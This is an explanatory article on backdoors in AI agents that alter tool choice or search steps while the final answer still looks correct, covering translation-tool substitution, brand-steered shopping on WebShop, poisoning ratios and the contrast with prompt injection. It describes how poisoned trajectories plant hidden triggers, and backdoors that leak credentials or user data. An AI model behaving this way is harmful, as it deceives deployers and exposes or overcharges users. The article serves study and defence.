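# Backdoors that corrupt an AI agent's intermediate actions while the final result looks correct

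## Agents, trajectories and backdoors

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task by taking actions, such as calling a translation service, searching a shop or running a shell command. It reads the result of each action and chooses the next, until it has an answer for the user. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only under a condition they chose. Gu and colleagues described backdoors in computer vision in 2017, and researchers later extended the idea to language models. Those backdoors corrupted the model's output, for example by producing a wrong label or a toxic reply. In an agent, a backdoor can also corrupt the actions that come before the output, which make up much of what the agent does.

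A backdoor can change an AI agent's intermediate thoughts and actions but leave its final answer correct. For example, suppose two agents translate the same sentence equally well. One chooses among several translation services, while the other always uses the same one, because an attacker with an interest in that service planted examples of the habit in the agent's training data. Nobody could tell the agents apart by reading only the translations. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment of this kind in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*. They called this class of attack Thought-Attack, though "thought-level backdoor" is more descriptive.

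The user can be harmed even when the answer is correct. Whoever runs the chosen service can read the text, which might be a contract or a doctor's letter, and Yang and colleagues note that a single call is enough for eavesdropping. If the service charges by the call, the attacker also collects money that might have gone to a competitor. Some backdoors take actions unrelated to the task. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained agents that leak the user's credentials while doing the requested work. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built one that fetches stored information about the user and sends it out disguised as a retrieval request.

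A fixed preference for one tool can be legitimate. A company may openly train its agent to use its own translator, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the same technique could be used to build personalised agents. The preference becomes an attack when an outsider chooses the tool and hides that choice from the people who deploy and use the agent.

### The loop of thought, action and observation

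Yang and colleagues base their description on ReAct, a widely used framework in which the model writes out some reasoning, called a thought, before each action. The user's request is $q$. At step $i$ the model produces a thought $t_i$ and an action $a_i$, and the environment (the website, the file system, the translation service) returns an observation $o_i$. Since the action usually follows directly from the thought, the two share one symbol, $ta_i$, which is a pair and not a product. Each step then looks like this:

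$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\ ta_{<i},\ o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i)$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ is a probability distribution over the model's possible next thoughts and actions, given the request and everything that has happened so far. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. The model samples its next thought and action from this distribution, and the environment $O$ takes the action and returns a result. At the last step, $N$, the pair $ta_N$ contains the final thought and the answer that the user sees.

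For the translation, $N$ could be as small as two. In $ta_1$, the model reasons that it needs a translation tool and calls one. The tool returns the translated text as $o_1$, and the model passes that text to the user in $ta_2$. The trajectory is the full record of the request, every thought, action and observation, and the answer.

Most actions that matter here are tool calls, which are structured requests that the model writes and the surrounding software executes. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists the common ways of making them, including OpenAI's function calling and the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools. In every case the model's output specifies which tool to call and what to send to it, so a change in $\theta$ can alter either.

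The history that each action is conditioned on also matters. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) stresses that agents write plans and tool outputs back into their context and reuse them, so later steps depend on earlier ones, which doesn't happen in a single question and answer. One altered call at step 1 can therefore affect every later step. An attacker who wants the final answer to stay correct needs the later steps to reach it despite the altered call.

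### Fine-tuning on trajectories

A general-purpose language model is often a mediocre agent, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. For agents, these examples are recorded trajectories of tasks, such as shopping, that a person or program has already carried out. Fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate these records by adjusting its weights so that, at each point in a trajectory, it gives a higher probability to the thought and action that came next.

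A model trained by this kind of imitation learns every step in the recorded examples, whether or not the task required it. If every translation example calls the same service, the model learns to call that service when it translates.

Yang and colleagues used two collections of trajectories: AgentInstruct, which has 1,866 from six kinds of task, and ToolBench, which has about 126,000. Developers seldom write so many by hand. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual supply chain, in which a developer downloads a base model from a public repository, then buys or downloads trajectories, pays people to produce them, or records a stronger "teacher" model working on real websites and tools. Developers increasingly use a teacher model because human demonstrations are so expensive. Outsiders contribute to nearly all of this material, and any of them could be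 the attacker.

### Trigger, payload and poisoned data

The condition that activates a backdoor is its trigger, and the action the attacker wants is its payload. Poisoned data are the training examples that tie the two together. Boisvert and colleagues put the attacker's aim as a policy with two modes:

$$\pi_{\theta'}(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{if } o \text{ contains the trigger} \\ \pi^{\star}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

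Here $o$ is everything the agent observes, including its instructions, and $\theta'$ denotes the weights after the attack. The policy $\pi^{\star}$ does the user's task correctly, and $\pi^{\dagger}$ carries out the payload. The same weights produce both policies, so a tester who never supplies the trigger sees only the good behaviour. The formula is idealized, since real backdoors sometimes fail to activate and sometimes activate without the trigger.

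Boisvert and colleagues illustrate the training data with two shopping examples that share a goal. The agent clicks on the required product in the clean example, but in the poisoned one the page contains the trigger and the agent sends data to an outside server.

A trigger can be a rare string of characters, a date, or an ordinary topic such as buying sneakers. Yang and colleagues think ordinary triggers change who gets hurt. With older backdoors, only the attacker knew the trigger, so the attacker typically used it, mainly against the company running the model. When the trigger is a common phrase or an everyday errand, ordinary users set off the backdoor without knowing, and the attacker profits from each of them.

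### Three forms, two ways of sorting them

Yang and colleagues divide agent backdoors into three forms. In a Query-Attack, the trigger is in the user's request. Their example is a shopping agent that searches only one brand's products when a user asks for sneakers. The corruption can begin with the agent's first thought or come later. For example, an agent that should delete one file might list the directory normally and then delete everything in it. In an Observation-Attack, the trigger is in something the environment returns. The agent searches the whole shop as usual, but if the favoured brand appears in the results, it buys that brand without weighing the alternatives. In a Thought-Attack, the agent reaches the right answer through intermediate steps that the attacker chose, as in the translation example.

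The altered training traces show the differences. In them, a hat marks anything that differs from a clean trace because of the attack, and $j$ is the last normal step.

| Form | Training trace | Where the trigger sits | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Attack | $(\hat{q}, \ldots, ta_j, \hat{ta}_{j+1}, \ldots, \hat{ta}_N)$ | The request | Altered |
| Observation-Attack | $(q, \ldots, ta_j, \hat{ta}_{j+1}, \ldots, \hat{ta}_N)$ | An observation | Altered |
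| Thought-Attack | $(q, \hat{ta}_1, \ldots, \hat{ta}_{N-1}, ta_N)$ | Left open | Unchanged |

In the last row, everything between the request and the answer has a hat, but the answer does not. The model is therefore trained to produce a correct $ta_N$ from a corrupted history. For all three, the attacker needs only ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of clean and poisoned traces.

The categories in the table can overlap, because Query-Attack and Observation-Attack are named after the location of the trigger, while Thought-Attack is named after the part of the trajectory that the attacker corrupts. In the translation experiment, the trigger was a request for a translation, so the backdoor is a Thought-Attack with its trigger in the query. Boisvert and colleagues later summarised the scheme as a classification by trigger location that includes "thought-level triggers", although the trigger in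 that experiment is not in a thought. Some backdoors also don't clearly fit any row. For example, the agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained respond to the date in the system message, the standing text that the operating software supplies before the user types anything.

Where the trigger sits and whether the final answer changes are clearer as separate questions. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) partly separates them. It keeps almost the same notation for the loop, lets the trigger sit in either the instruction or the environment (a particular file in a directory, for example), and allows the malicious action at any intermediate step. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they worked only with ReAct and tried each form on a single task, but they expect the analysis to carry over because agents share similar reasoning.

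### What the attacker changes along the way

Backdoors that leave the final result correct also differ in how they change the trajectory. In a substitution, the agent uses the attacker's preferred tool instead of an equivalent one. The trajectory has the same number of calls and the same structure as a clean one, and only the tool's name differs.

Steering changes what the agent looks for or chooses but leaves the tools alone. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) describes a shopping agent that switches from one online marketplace to another and still returns the cheapest suitable phone. Correctness is less strictly defined here than it is for a translation. A pair of shoes can meet every requirement the user stated and still be a worse buy than something the agent never looked at, so whether the result counts as correct depends on how strictly someone checks it.

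When a backdoor adds a call, the agent makes the legitimate tool call and also an unrequested one. The legitimate call can still work normally, so the final answer need not be affected. The extra call is easy to see in the trajectory, but anyone who checks only the answer will miss it.

### How a backdoor differs from prompt injection

An attacker can cause all of these corruptions without touching the model's training. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that the model reads while it works, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool, and the model follows them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. It sorts attackers by what they control. Controlling training data allows data poisoning, controlling the model's parameters allows model poisoning, and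 controlling documents or web pages the model reads at run time allows indirect prompt injection.

A prompt injection enters the loop through $q$ or $o_{<i}$ and leaves $\theta$ unchanged, whereas a backdoor is a change in $\theta$. A successful injection may therefore well work on a model that nobody has tampered with. The text that triggers a backdoor need not tell the model to do anything. For example, a brand appearing in a list of search results is enough to trigger a backdoored model, while a clean model given the same list shops normally. The two attacks are easy to confuse when a backdoor's trigger sits in an observation, because in both cases something on a web page precedes the bad action. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) even treats agent backdoors and indirect prompt injection as the same thing.

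Deleting the injected text ends a prompt injection, but a backdoor stays in the weights and activates at the next trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that cleaning the inputs cannot remove a trigger that is an ordinary contextual cue unless the defender knows what the cue is.

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against agents and distinguishes prompt injections from backdoors. It counts 57 distinct prompt-injection attacks, 52 of which take effect when the agent processes the attacker's content. All 19 backdoors it counts wait for a trigger, partly because of how the review defines a backdoor. That definition covers conditional behaviour hidden in an agent's skills, workflows or chat template (the file that formats a conversation before the model reads it), as well as in the model's weights. It may be impossible to determine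 from the trajectory alone what caused an agent's behaviour. Xu and colleagues describe attackers who poison tool documentation so that an agent chooses a malicious tool in place of the legitimate one, even though the model's weights are clean.

Prompt injection can also create a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues planted injections in the environment where a teacher model was collecting trajectories. The teacher obeyed some of them, and a smaller student model was then fine-tuned on its trajectories. Before fine-tuning, the injected text made the student take the malicious action in 17% of tasks on τ-Bench, a test of tool use, and in 41% on WebArena, a test of web browsing. After fine-tuning, the rates were 100% and about 92%. The initial rates measure ordinary prompt injection, and the increase is the effect of training on the poisoned trajectories.

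## Replacing one tool with another that gives the same answer

A substitution changes only which tool the agent calls, so very little in the trajectory looks odd. Yang and colleagues produced the first case in 2024, when they trained an agent to favour one of three translation tools. They found that training data can shift an agent's choice of tool while the agent still completes its tasks. The size of the effect is less clear, as is whether "backdoor" is the right word for it.

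### The training objective

Yang and colleagues write the training objective for Thought-Attack like this:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(q,\,\hat{ta}_1,\ldots,\hat{ta}_{N-1},\,ta_N)\sim\hat{D}_t}\left[\ \prod_{i=1}^{N-1}\pi_\theta(\hat{ta}_i\mid q,\hat{ta}_{<i},\hat{o}_{<i})\ \cdot\ \pi_\theta(ta_N\mid q,\hat{ta}_{<N},\hat{o}_{<N})\right]$$

Here $\hat{D}_t$ is the set of poisoned trajectories, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over that set. The bracketed expression is the probability that the model reproduces a whole trajectory, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The attacker wants weights $\theta$ that maximize the average.

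Each factor under the product sign is the probability that, at one of the attacker's steps, the model produces the thought and action the attacker wants next. A translation may need only one such step, in which the model reads the request, reasons that it should use the favoured tool, and calls it.

The last factor is the probability that the model then gives the correct answer, $ta_N$. Since the factors multiply, a model is likely to reproduce the trajectory only if it is likely both to call the favoured tool and then to answer correctly. If each probability is 0.9, it reproduces the trajectory with probability 0.81.

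The observations have hats because the attacker's choice of tool may change them, even though the attacker doesn't write them. In an example from the slides by Yang and colleagues, a shopping agent searches eBay, the attacker's choice, instead of Amazon. The two shops return different lists of sneakers, but the same Puma pair is the best buy on both, so the user gets the same recommendation.

In the first version of their paper, from February 2024, Yang and colleagues assumed that the observations also stayed the same. They rightly dropped this assumption in the October version, because two translation services often word a sentence differently. An "unchanged" answer is therefore still correct but may not match the clean agent's answer word for word. In a footnote to the February version, they also place the trigger for this form of attack in the user's request, while the later formula doesn't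 specify where the trigger is. In both versions, they treat every step before the last as altered. They call this a simplification, though it fits their translation experiment.

Without the hats, this would be the objective for ordinary fine-tuning on clean trajectories. It has no separate term for the payload or for secrecy. Yang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could carry out a Thought-Attack by supplying only data, without access to the model's weights.

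### Eighty translations

Yang and colleagues didn't have enough computing power to use all of ToolBench, so they kept only the tasks about films, maps, translation, transport and education. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA2-7B on the remaining trajectories, which numbered about 4,000. Of these, 80 were translation tasks. Three tools in the collection could do them: Bidirectional Text Language Translation, Translate All Languages and Translate_v3. The researchers chose Translate_v3 as the target, the tool that the imagined attacker wants the agent to use.

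Yang and colleagues didn't have to write any malicious examples for the translation experiments, because they selected from trajectories that ToolBench already contained. For the shopping experiments in the same paper, they had GPT-4 generate the poisoned trajectories. They call the share of the 80 translation trajectories that use the target tool the relative poisoning ratio, $k$, so $80k$ trajectories use the target and $40(1-k)$ use each of its two rivals. The absolute poisoning ratio is $80k$ divided by the size of the whole training set.

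| Relative ratio $k$ | Trajectories with the target | Trajectories with each rival | Target's share of all 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean) | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| 25% | 20 | 30 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 1% |
| 75% | 60 | 10 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 80 | 0 | 2% |

Yang and colleagues point out that a ratio of 100% is feasible here. The attacker wants the target tool used for every translation, so every translation in the training set can demonstrate that. The other 98% of the set contains no translations. The same ratio would be impractical for many other backdoors, because the model also needs to see how to behave when the trigger is absent.

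Each of the 80 trajectories is a valid solution to a real request, with a sensible thought, a suitable tool and a finished task. A reviewer who read them one at a time would find nothing wrong, because the poisoning lies in how often each tool is used across the whole set. Yang and colleagues advise people who use third-party data to check the quality and toxicity of the trajectories before training on them. That check could help against a trajectory that deletes files, but it would do little here unless the reviewer also counted how often each tool appears and knew that the three tools are interchangeable.

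A lopsided count wouldn't prove much either. A developer who subscribes to only one translation service will record trajectories that use only that service. Data generated by a teacher model that uses one tool more than others can be lopsided too.

### What the proportions should teach

It is possible to work out roughly what an agent should learn from each mixture. Suppose that nothing in a translation request gives away which tool the training example used. Let $p$ be the probability that the model calls the target tool, and let it divide the remaining probability evenly between the rivals. Training software usually works with the logarithms of probabilities, which turns the product in the objective into a sum. For the choice of tool, the average over the 80 examples is then

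$$k\log p+(1-k)\log\frac{1-p}{2}$$

This is largest when $p=k$, so a model that imitates its data perfectly copies the proportions in it. It will call the target for a quarter of translations if a quarter of the examples do, and for all of them if all the examples do.

By this reasoning, an agent trained on an even split ($k\approx 33\%$, or about 27 of the 80 trajectories) would call the target tool for a third of translations. The 25% mixture is below that level, so the tool the attacker supposedly favours is the least common of the three. Even at 100%, the target tool appears in only about 53 more trajectories than it would under an even split, or roughly 1.3% of the training set.

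Real agents will depart from the formula. LLaMA2-7B may have preferences before fine-tuning, and 80 examples may be too few to override them. The results also depend on whether the software running the model samples from its probabilities or always takes the most probable action. If it always takes the most probable action, an agent that had learned the 50% mixture exactly would call the target every time, because it would give the target twice the probability of either rival. With the 25% mixture, it would never call the target.

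### What the agents did

Yang and colleagues tested the models on 100 translation requests and 100 requests about other things. For both groups they report the pass rate, which is the share of tasks the agent completed. For the translation requests they also report two attack success rates. One is the share of runs in which the agent used only the target tool, and the other is the share in which it called that tool at least once.

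Every run that passes the strict test also passes the loose one, so the loose rate can never be lower. The rates differ when the agent calls both the target and another tool in the same run, perhaps because one of them returned an error. Yang and colleagues connect the loose measure with eavesdropping, for which one call is enough, and the strict measure with a case where the agent isn't supposed to use the target tool at all. The second pairing seems odd, since a single call to a forbidden tool would already be a violation. The strict measure is better suited to a vendor who wants to take all of the paid traffic from its rivals.

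Yang and colleagues chart the results for all five mixtures but give no numbers in the text. They report that the poisoned agents had pass rates similar to the clean agent's. Judging by both attack success rates, poisoning made the agents more likely to call the target tool for translations. The researchers conclude that an attacker can control the steps an agent takes while its translations remain correct.

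In the February version, Yang and colleagues said they aimed to make the agent always call the target tool, which is a stronger result than making it "more likely" to do so. That version tested only the 0%, 50% and 100% mixtures and reported only the strict measure, which then required the agent to use only the target tool and to use it successfully. The October version added the 25% and 75% mixtures and the looser measure.

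The similar pass rates don't rule out a real loss of several percentage points, because with 100 requests, chance alone can move a measured rate by up to about ten points in either direction. The pass rate also doesn't measure differences in quality between two translations that both count as complete.

### A baseline that is low by construction

The clean agent in this experiment was trained on the 0% mixture, which contains 40 translations with each of the other two tools and none with the target tool. This in effect taught it to use the other two, so it would naturally seldom call the target. Any mixture that includes the target will look like a successful attack compared with that baseline.

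As an extreme case, suppose an honest developer adds the target tool to the training data and gives all three tools an equal share. An agent trained on this data might well go from almost never calling the target tool to calling it for a third of translations. Measured against the 0% agent, that would be an attack success rate of 33%, even though there was no attack. A fairer baseline would be an agent trained on the even split. Yang and colleagues didn't test one, and their nearest mixtures were 25% and 50%.

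The 100% mixture is the least affected by this problem. If an agent trained on it calls the target for nearly every translation, an even split could hardly explain the result. Part of the effect may still come from the tool rather than the training, because Translate_v3's name or description may make the model more likely to call the tool once it has seen it. Repeating the experiment with each of the three tools as the target would have separated the two influences, but the paper reports only one target.

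Yang and colleagues took their trajectories from the part of ToolBench in which all the functions relevant to a request belong to one tool. Changing the proportions of the tools therefore probably changed the requests too, so the five agents may have trained on somewhat different translation tasks. The researchers also trained a retrieval model, a separate program that selects tools that seem relevant to a request. An agent can't choose a tool that the retrieval model leaves out, and the paper doesn't report how often all three translators were available for the test requests.

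The central claim is still plausible. Fine-tuning is supposed to make a model imitate its examples, so it would be surprising if 80 demonstrations of the same habit had no effect. The experiment is good evidence that the substitution can work, but it doesn't reliably measure the size of the effect.

### Backdoor or bias

Agents that nobody has tampered with also prefer some tools to others. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured these preferences in seven models. The researchers assembled ten groups of five tools that could do the same job and wrote 100 requests for each group. Models tend to pick tools listed early, so the researchers ran each request five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once. Yang and colleagues do not describe doing this in their experiment.

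Blankenstein and colleagues define tool-selection bias as a systematic tendency to favour some tools "for reasons unrelated to the APIs' true relevance or utility for the task", where an API is the interface through which software calls a tool. A model with no bias would choose each of $K$ equivalent tools with probability $1/K$. If $P_i$ is the share of choices that tool $i$ actually gets, the bias is

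$$\delta=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i-\frac{1}{K}\right|$$

This is the fraction of the model's choices that would have to move to a different tool for all the tools to be chosen equally often. The averages for the seven models ranged from about 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Among tools that turn addresses into map coordinates, the models chose one far more often than the others. ToolLLaMA-2-7B, which comes from the same project as ToolBench and is probably the untampered model most closely related to the translation agent, scored 0.28.

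The formula also applies to the training mixtures in the translation experiment. With three tools, the distance from an even split is 0.08 for the 25% mixture, 0.17 for 50%, 0.42 for 75% and 0.67 for 100%. For the clean mixture it is 0.33, because the target tool is never used. So the data that Yang and colleagues call clean are further from an even split than two of the four mixtures they call poisoned. An agent that copied the 50% mixture exactly would score lower than any of the averages in *BiasBusters*, although the comparison is rough because those groups had five tools.

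If we judge by behaviour alone, the translation agent has a bias. Its preference for one tool fits the definition in *BiasBusters*, and at moderate ratios that preference may be no stronger than those of ordinary models.

Yang and colleagues argue for treating the behaviour as a backdoor mainly because of its consequences, since ordinary users trigger it unknowingly and the attacker profits. This is a good reason to worry about ordinary triggers, but it doesn't distinguish a backdoor from a bias, because users of a merely biased agent also trigger its preference unknowingly and the favoured company also profits. Blankenstein and colleagues warn that if the leading models all favour the same provider, its competitors could lose business to it under pay-per-request pricing even though their tools are just as good.

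The difference lies more in the role of the trigger. An agent with a typical backdoor could carry out the payload at any time but does so only when the trigger is present. For example, an agent that leaks a password on certain dates could also leak it on other dates. In the translation experiment, the trigger is a request for a translation, and an agent has little reason to call a translator at any other time. The 100 other requests give the agent no natural occasion to show a preference between translators, so describing its policy as having a good mode and a bad mode doesn't really fit.

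An agent that favoured the target tool only for contracts, and used all three tools evenly for everything else, would have a trigger in the fuller sense. Yang and colleagues didn't test anything like that with tools. Their shopping experiments come closer, since the trigger there is one kind of product among many the agent can buy.

The translation agent counts as backdoored because an attacker arranged the data that gave it its preference, but careless data collection could produce an identical agent. Dropping the requirement of an attacker altogether would be unwise, because all seven models in *BiasBusters* would then count as backdoored.

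An agent's preference for one translation tool should be fairly easy to find for anyone who thinks of looking at the tool calls. A tester can ask for a few hundred translations and count the tools the agent uses, without having to guess a trigger such as a rare string or a particular date. But the count won't explain the preference. To show that there was an attack, an investigator would need to know where the training data came from, or who runs the favoured tool and what they do with the text.

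Comparing the agent's tool choices with those of other models gives only weak evidence of a backdoor. Blankenstein and colleagues found that five of the models they tested, each from a different developer, tended to favour the same tools, so an agent with an unusual favourite might seem suspicious. But GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA also differed from the rest, and neither is known to have been poisoned. The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a tool's description matched the request, and small changes to the descriptions could shift the choice. But none of the innocent causes the researchers examined, alone or together, fully explained the preferences.

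For the user, the remedy can be the same in either case. Blankenstein and colleagues propose filtering the tools down to those that suit the request, then picking one at random. This would remove most of the advantage an attacker had trained into the agent. With three equivalent translators, however, the attacker's tool would still receive about a third of the texts. That may be acceptable if the concern is fair competition, but it is a poor result if the tool is spying on its users.

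### Newer models

No one seems to have published a replication of the translation experiment on a newer model. Several later projects are similar, but each changes either the result the user gets or how the attacker gets in.

*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, from 2025, tests GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B with attacks modelled partly on those of Yang and colleagues. The backdoored agents deleted files, removed rows from a database or bought a particular brand of shoe. None of the three tasks involved replacing a tool with an equivalent one. Half of the training data was poisoned, compared with 2% in the translation experiment, because the researchers wanted to test their defence against a powerful attacker.

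The tasks in *BackdoorAgent*, from 2026, have a similar limitation for this purpose, because the user ends up with a bad result that looks good. A question-answering agent gives fluent but incorrect answers, a coding agent destroys data while seeming to write proper code, and a web agent buys the wrong item while appearing to complete the purchase. In the kind of substitution Yang and colleagues studied, the result is good, so checking it more carefully wouldn't reveal the substitution. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained do complete the user's task, but their backdoor adds a call instead of replacing one.

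There is stronger evidence that newer models can be steered towards a chosen tool at all. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection* (2025) reports high success rates across eight language models and four retrieval programs. The attacker writes a misleading description for a tool, with one part meant to get the tool onto the agent's list and another to get the agent to pick it. This is prompt injection and involves no training.

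A test in *BiasBusters* comes closest to the training half of the experiment. Blankenstein and colleagues continued training Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, on about 3.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text filled with one tool's description. This strengthened the model's bias towards that tool's provider. But the text described the tool rather than showing an agent using it, so the test doesn't show how many demonstrations an attacker would need.

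Any model that learns by imitating trajectories should pick up, to some degree, how often each tool is used in them, and there is no obvious reason newer models would differ. Newer models may start with stronger preferences, though, and 80 examples might not be enough to change those. Nobody appears to have measured how the number of examples needed grows with the model's size or ability.

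## Steering the choice of seller or the path of a search

An agent that switches to a different translator still gives the user a good translation, while a shopping agent that looks at fewer sellers may return a different product. The product can still match the user's request, such as black sneakers in the right size and within budget. But because the attacker has narrowed the options, the user may end up with a worse or more expensive pair than a full search would have found.

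Yang and colleagues tested this kind of steering with their Query-Attack and Observation-Attack in the same 2024 paper as the translation experiment. They judged the agents partly by scoring how well each purchase matched the request.

### How WebShop scores a purchase

The experiments used a simulated online shop that Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe in *WebShop*. It has about 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written requests. The agent reads a request, types searches, opens product pages, picks options such as size, and presses the buy button, which ends the task. The software then computes a reward between 0 and 1:

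$$r = m\cdot\frac{a+b+c}{A+B+1}$$

The user asks for $A$ attributes (properties such as "waterproof") and $B$ options (choices such as colour and size). The purchased product has $a$ of those attributes and $b$ of those options. The term $c$ is 1 if the price is within the user's limit and 0 otherwise. The factor $m$ lowers the reward when the agent buys the wrong kind of product.

Suppose a user wants waterproof black sneakers in size 10 for under $170. The request has four requirements, made up of one attribute (waterproof), two options (black and size 10) and a price limit. A pair that meets all four scores 1. The same pair in size 9 scores 0.75, or 0.5 if it also costs $180.

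The reward formula has no term for brand, and a $165 pair of shoes gets the same reward as a $120 pair. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can earn the full reward with a product other than the one the request was based on, because several products may fit. So a backdoored agent that always found a pair of the attacker's brand meeting every stated requirement would get a perfect reward, even if the shoes were overpriced.

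Researchers usually report the average reward multiplied by 100. Expert human shoppers averaged 82.1 and earned the full reward on 59.6% of requests, so an imperfect purchase is not a sign of tampering.

### Two ways of favouring a brand

When a user asks for sneakers, the Query-Attack agent adds the favoured brand's name to its first search, while the Observation-Attack agent searches normally and picks the brand if it appears in the results.

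The slides by Yang and colleagues illustrate both attacks with a request for size 10 black sneakers under $170. A clean agent finds a Puma pair at $120 to $160 and buys it. The Query-Attack agent searches only for the favoured brand, so it never sees the Puma pair and buys one at $130 to $200. The Observation-Attack agent sees the Puma pair next to one from the favoured brand at $140 to $200, and buys the latter. Both backdoored agents might stay within budget, depending on the version of the shoe they choose, but the Puma pair was the better buy.

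Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-Chat on AgentInstruct, which includes 351 shopping trajectories. They added up to 50 poisoned trajectories, in which GPT-4 had shopped for sneakers while favouring the brand. They kept only those that served the attacker's aim and earned a reward above 0.6, so the agents learned from fairly good purchases. Fifty poisoned trajectories make up 12.5% of the shopping data and 2.6% of the whole training set.

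The researchers compared the poisoned agents with two clean ones. They trained one on the original collection and the other on that collection plus 50 clean trajectories for the same requests as the poisoned trajectories. The second comparison matters because adding any 50 sneaker trajectories could change how an agent shops for sneakers.

They tested each agent on 100 sneaker requests. For the Observation-Attack, they used only requests for which normal search results include the favoured brand, because the backdoor can't activate otherwise. These requests therefore differ from the other set, and the same clean agent scores slightly differently on the two.

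| Experiment | Training data | Attack success | Pass rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Attack | Original collection | 0% | 86% | 65.36 |
| Query-Attack | With 50 honest trajectories | 0% | 84% | 61.78 |
| Query-Attack | With 50 poisoned trajectories | 100% | 94% | 48.33 |
| Observation-Attack | Original collection | 9% | 86% | 64.47 |
| Observation-Attack | With 50 honest trajectories | 7% | 86% | 54.76 |
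| Observation-Attack | With 50 poisoned trajectories | 78% | 89% | 39.98 |

The Query-Attack worked every time. The Observation-Attack was less reliable, which Yang and colleagues think is because responding to a trigger in search results is harder for an agent to learn than responding to one in the request. Agents without the backdoor also chose the brand in 7% to 9% of the Observation-Attack tests, so the poisoning added about 70 percentage points.

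Both backdoors mostly stayed inactive when the user wanted something else. On 200 requests that didn't mention sneakers, the agent with the full Query-Attack bought the favoured brand once. Its average reward was 60.75, close to the clean agents' 58.64 and 61.74. The Query-Attack agents made accidental purchases only on requests about shoes, which are close in meaning to the trigger.

Yang and colleagues also tried a broader trigger that covered shirts, boots and other clothing. Attack success fell to 68% for the Query-Attack and 61% for the Observation-Attack. They suggest that it fell because the clean training data already contained requests for such goods in which the agent chose other brands.

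### Why the reward fell

The poisoned agents earned 17 points less reward in the Query-Attack and 24 less in the Observation-Attack than the agent trained on the original collection. But the 50 honest trajectories also lowered the reward, by almost 4 points in the first experiment and almost 10 in the second. Compared with the agents trained on that honest data, which is the fairer comparison, the poisoned agents lost about 13 and 15 points. This suggests that the two attacks did about the same damage.

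Yang and colleagues give two reasons for the loss. If the favoured brand has no pair in the right colour or size, the agent may keep opening pages and going back until it runs out of turns. When it does buy a pair, the best one from that brand is often worse than the best one in the whole shop.

The second reason probably explains most of the loss. An agent that runs out of turns hasn't completed its task, so if this happened often, the pass rate should have fallen, but it was higher for the poisoned agents than for the clean ones. If failed tasks earned no reward, the poisoned agents' completed tasks earned an average reward of about 51 in the Query-Attack and 45 in the Observation-Attack, compared with about 74 and 64 for the agents trained on the 50 honest trajectories. So the poisoned agents completed their purchases but bought shoes that met fewer of the requirements.

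### Pass or fail, or a matter of degree

Yang and colleagues define the pass rate as the share of requests that the agent completes successfully. They probably count a request as completed if the agent buys something suitable enough, though they don't say how suitable it must be. They can't mean only purchases that earn the full reward, because a pass rate of 94% would then imply an average reward of at least 94.

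A tester who looked only at the pass rate would have had no reason to suspect the poisoned agents and might even have preferred them, but the reward showed that something was wrong. Whether a steered purchase "looks correct" therefore depends on how finely the tester grades it. A measure that also compared the price with that of the cheapest suitable pair might expose steering that WebShop's reward misses.

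The average reward is noisy, though. With five poisoned trajectories, the Query-Attack succeeded in 37% of tests and the average reward was 49.72. With 10, the attack succeeded in 51% of tests, yet the reward was 64.15, higher than that of the clean agent trained on extra honest data. With 40, the attack succeeded in 100% of tests and the reward was 56.46. Chance alone can move an average over 100 requests by several points, so the exact size of the loss at 50 trajectories is not very reliable.

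The pattern reversed in one experiment, in which Yang and colleagues mixed about 3,800 general conversations into the training data, as a developer might do to keep an agent good at ordinary chat. On sneaker requests, the clean agent earned a reward of 47.38, compared with 48.55 for the Query-Attack agent and 46.55 for the Observation-Attack agent. The reward barely changed, but the pass rate fell from 92% for the clean agent to 83% and 80% for the attacked agents. The attacks still succeeded 99% and 64% of the time. A graded score can therefore stay nearly the same even when an attack steers most purchases. The reward may have changed little here because the clean agent was already buying shoes that met only some of the requirements.

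A fall in reward doesn't prove steering either. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026) reports WebShop scores for four models before and after backdoor training, on tasks without the trigger, where the backdoor wasn't active. Llama-3.1-8B's score still fell from 55.33 to 42.39, about as large a loss as in the sneaker experiments. The other three models improved by one to two points.

Outside a benchmark, a purchase may have no graded score. WebShop can compute one because it stores a hidden list of attributes for every product and records which product each request was based on. A real customer sees one pair of shoes and a price, and would have to repeat the search to find out which products the agent skipped.

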